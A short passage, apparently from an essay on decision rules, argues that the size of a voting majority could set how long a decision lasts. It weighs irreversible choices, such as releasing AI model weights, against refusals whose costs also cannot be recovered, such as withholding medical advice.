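Alternatively, a simple majority could choose the answer, and the size of that majority could determine how long it lasts. Fifty-one votes might settle the question for one year and 67 for five. The choice of answer then satisfies all of May's conditions. A permanent minority would gain nothing, but a group that wants a threshold only for stability would get stability without favouring either option.

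Frequent votes create uncertainty for anyone who relies on the result, and some decisions cannot be provisional. If X is releasing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, no later vote can recall them, whereas refusing for a year leaves the release possible. This reason to favour refusal comes from the options themselves. It is much weaker for medical advice, because a patient who needed the advice during the year of refusal cannot get that year back either.
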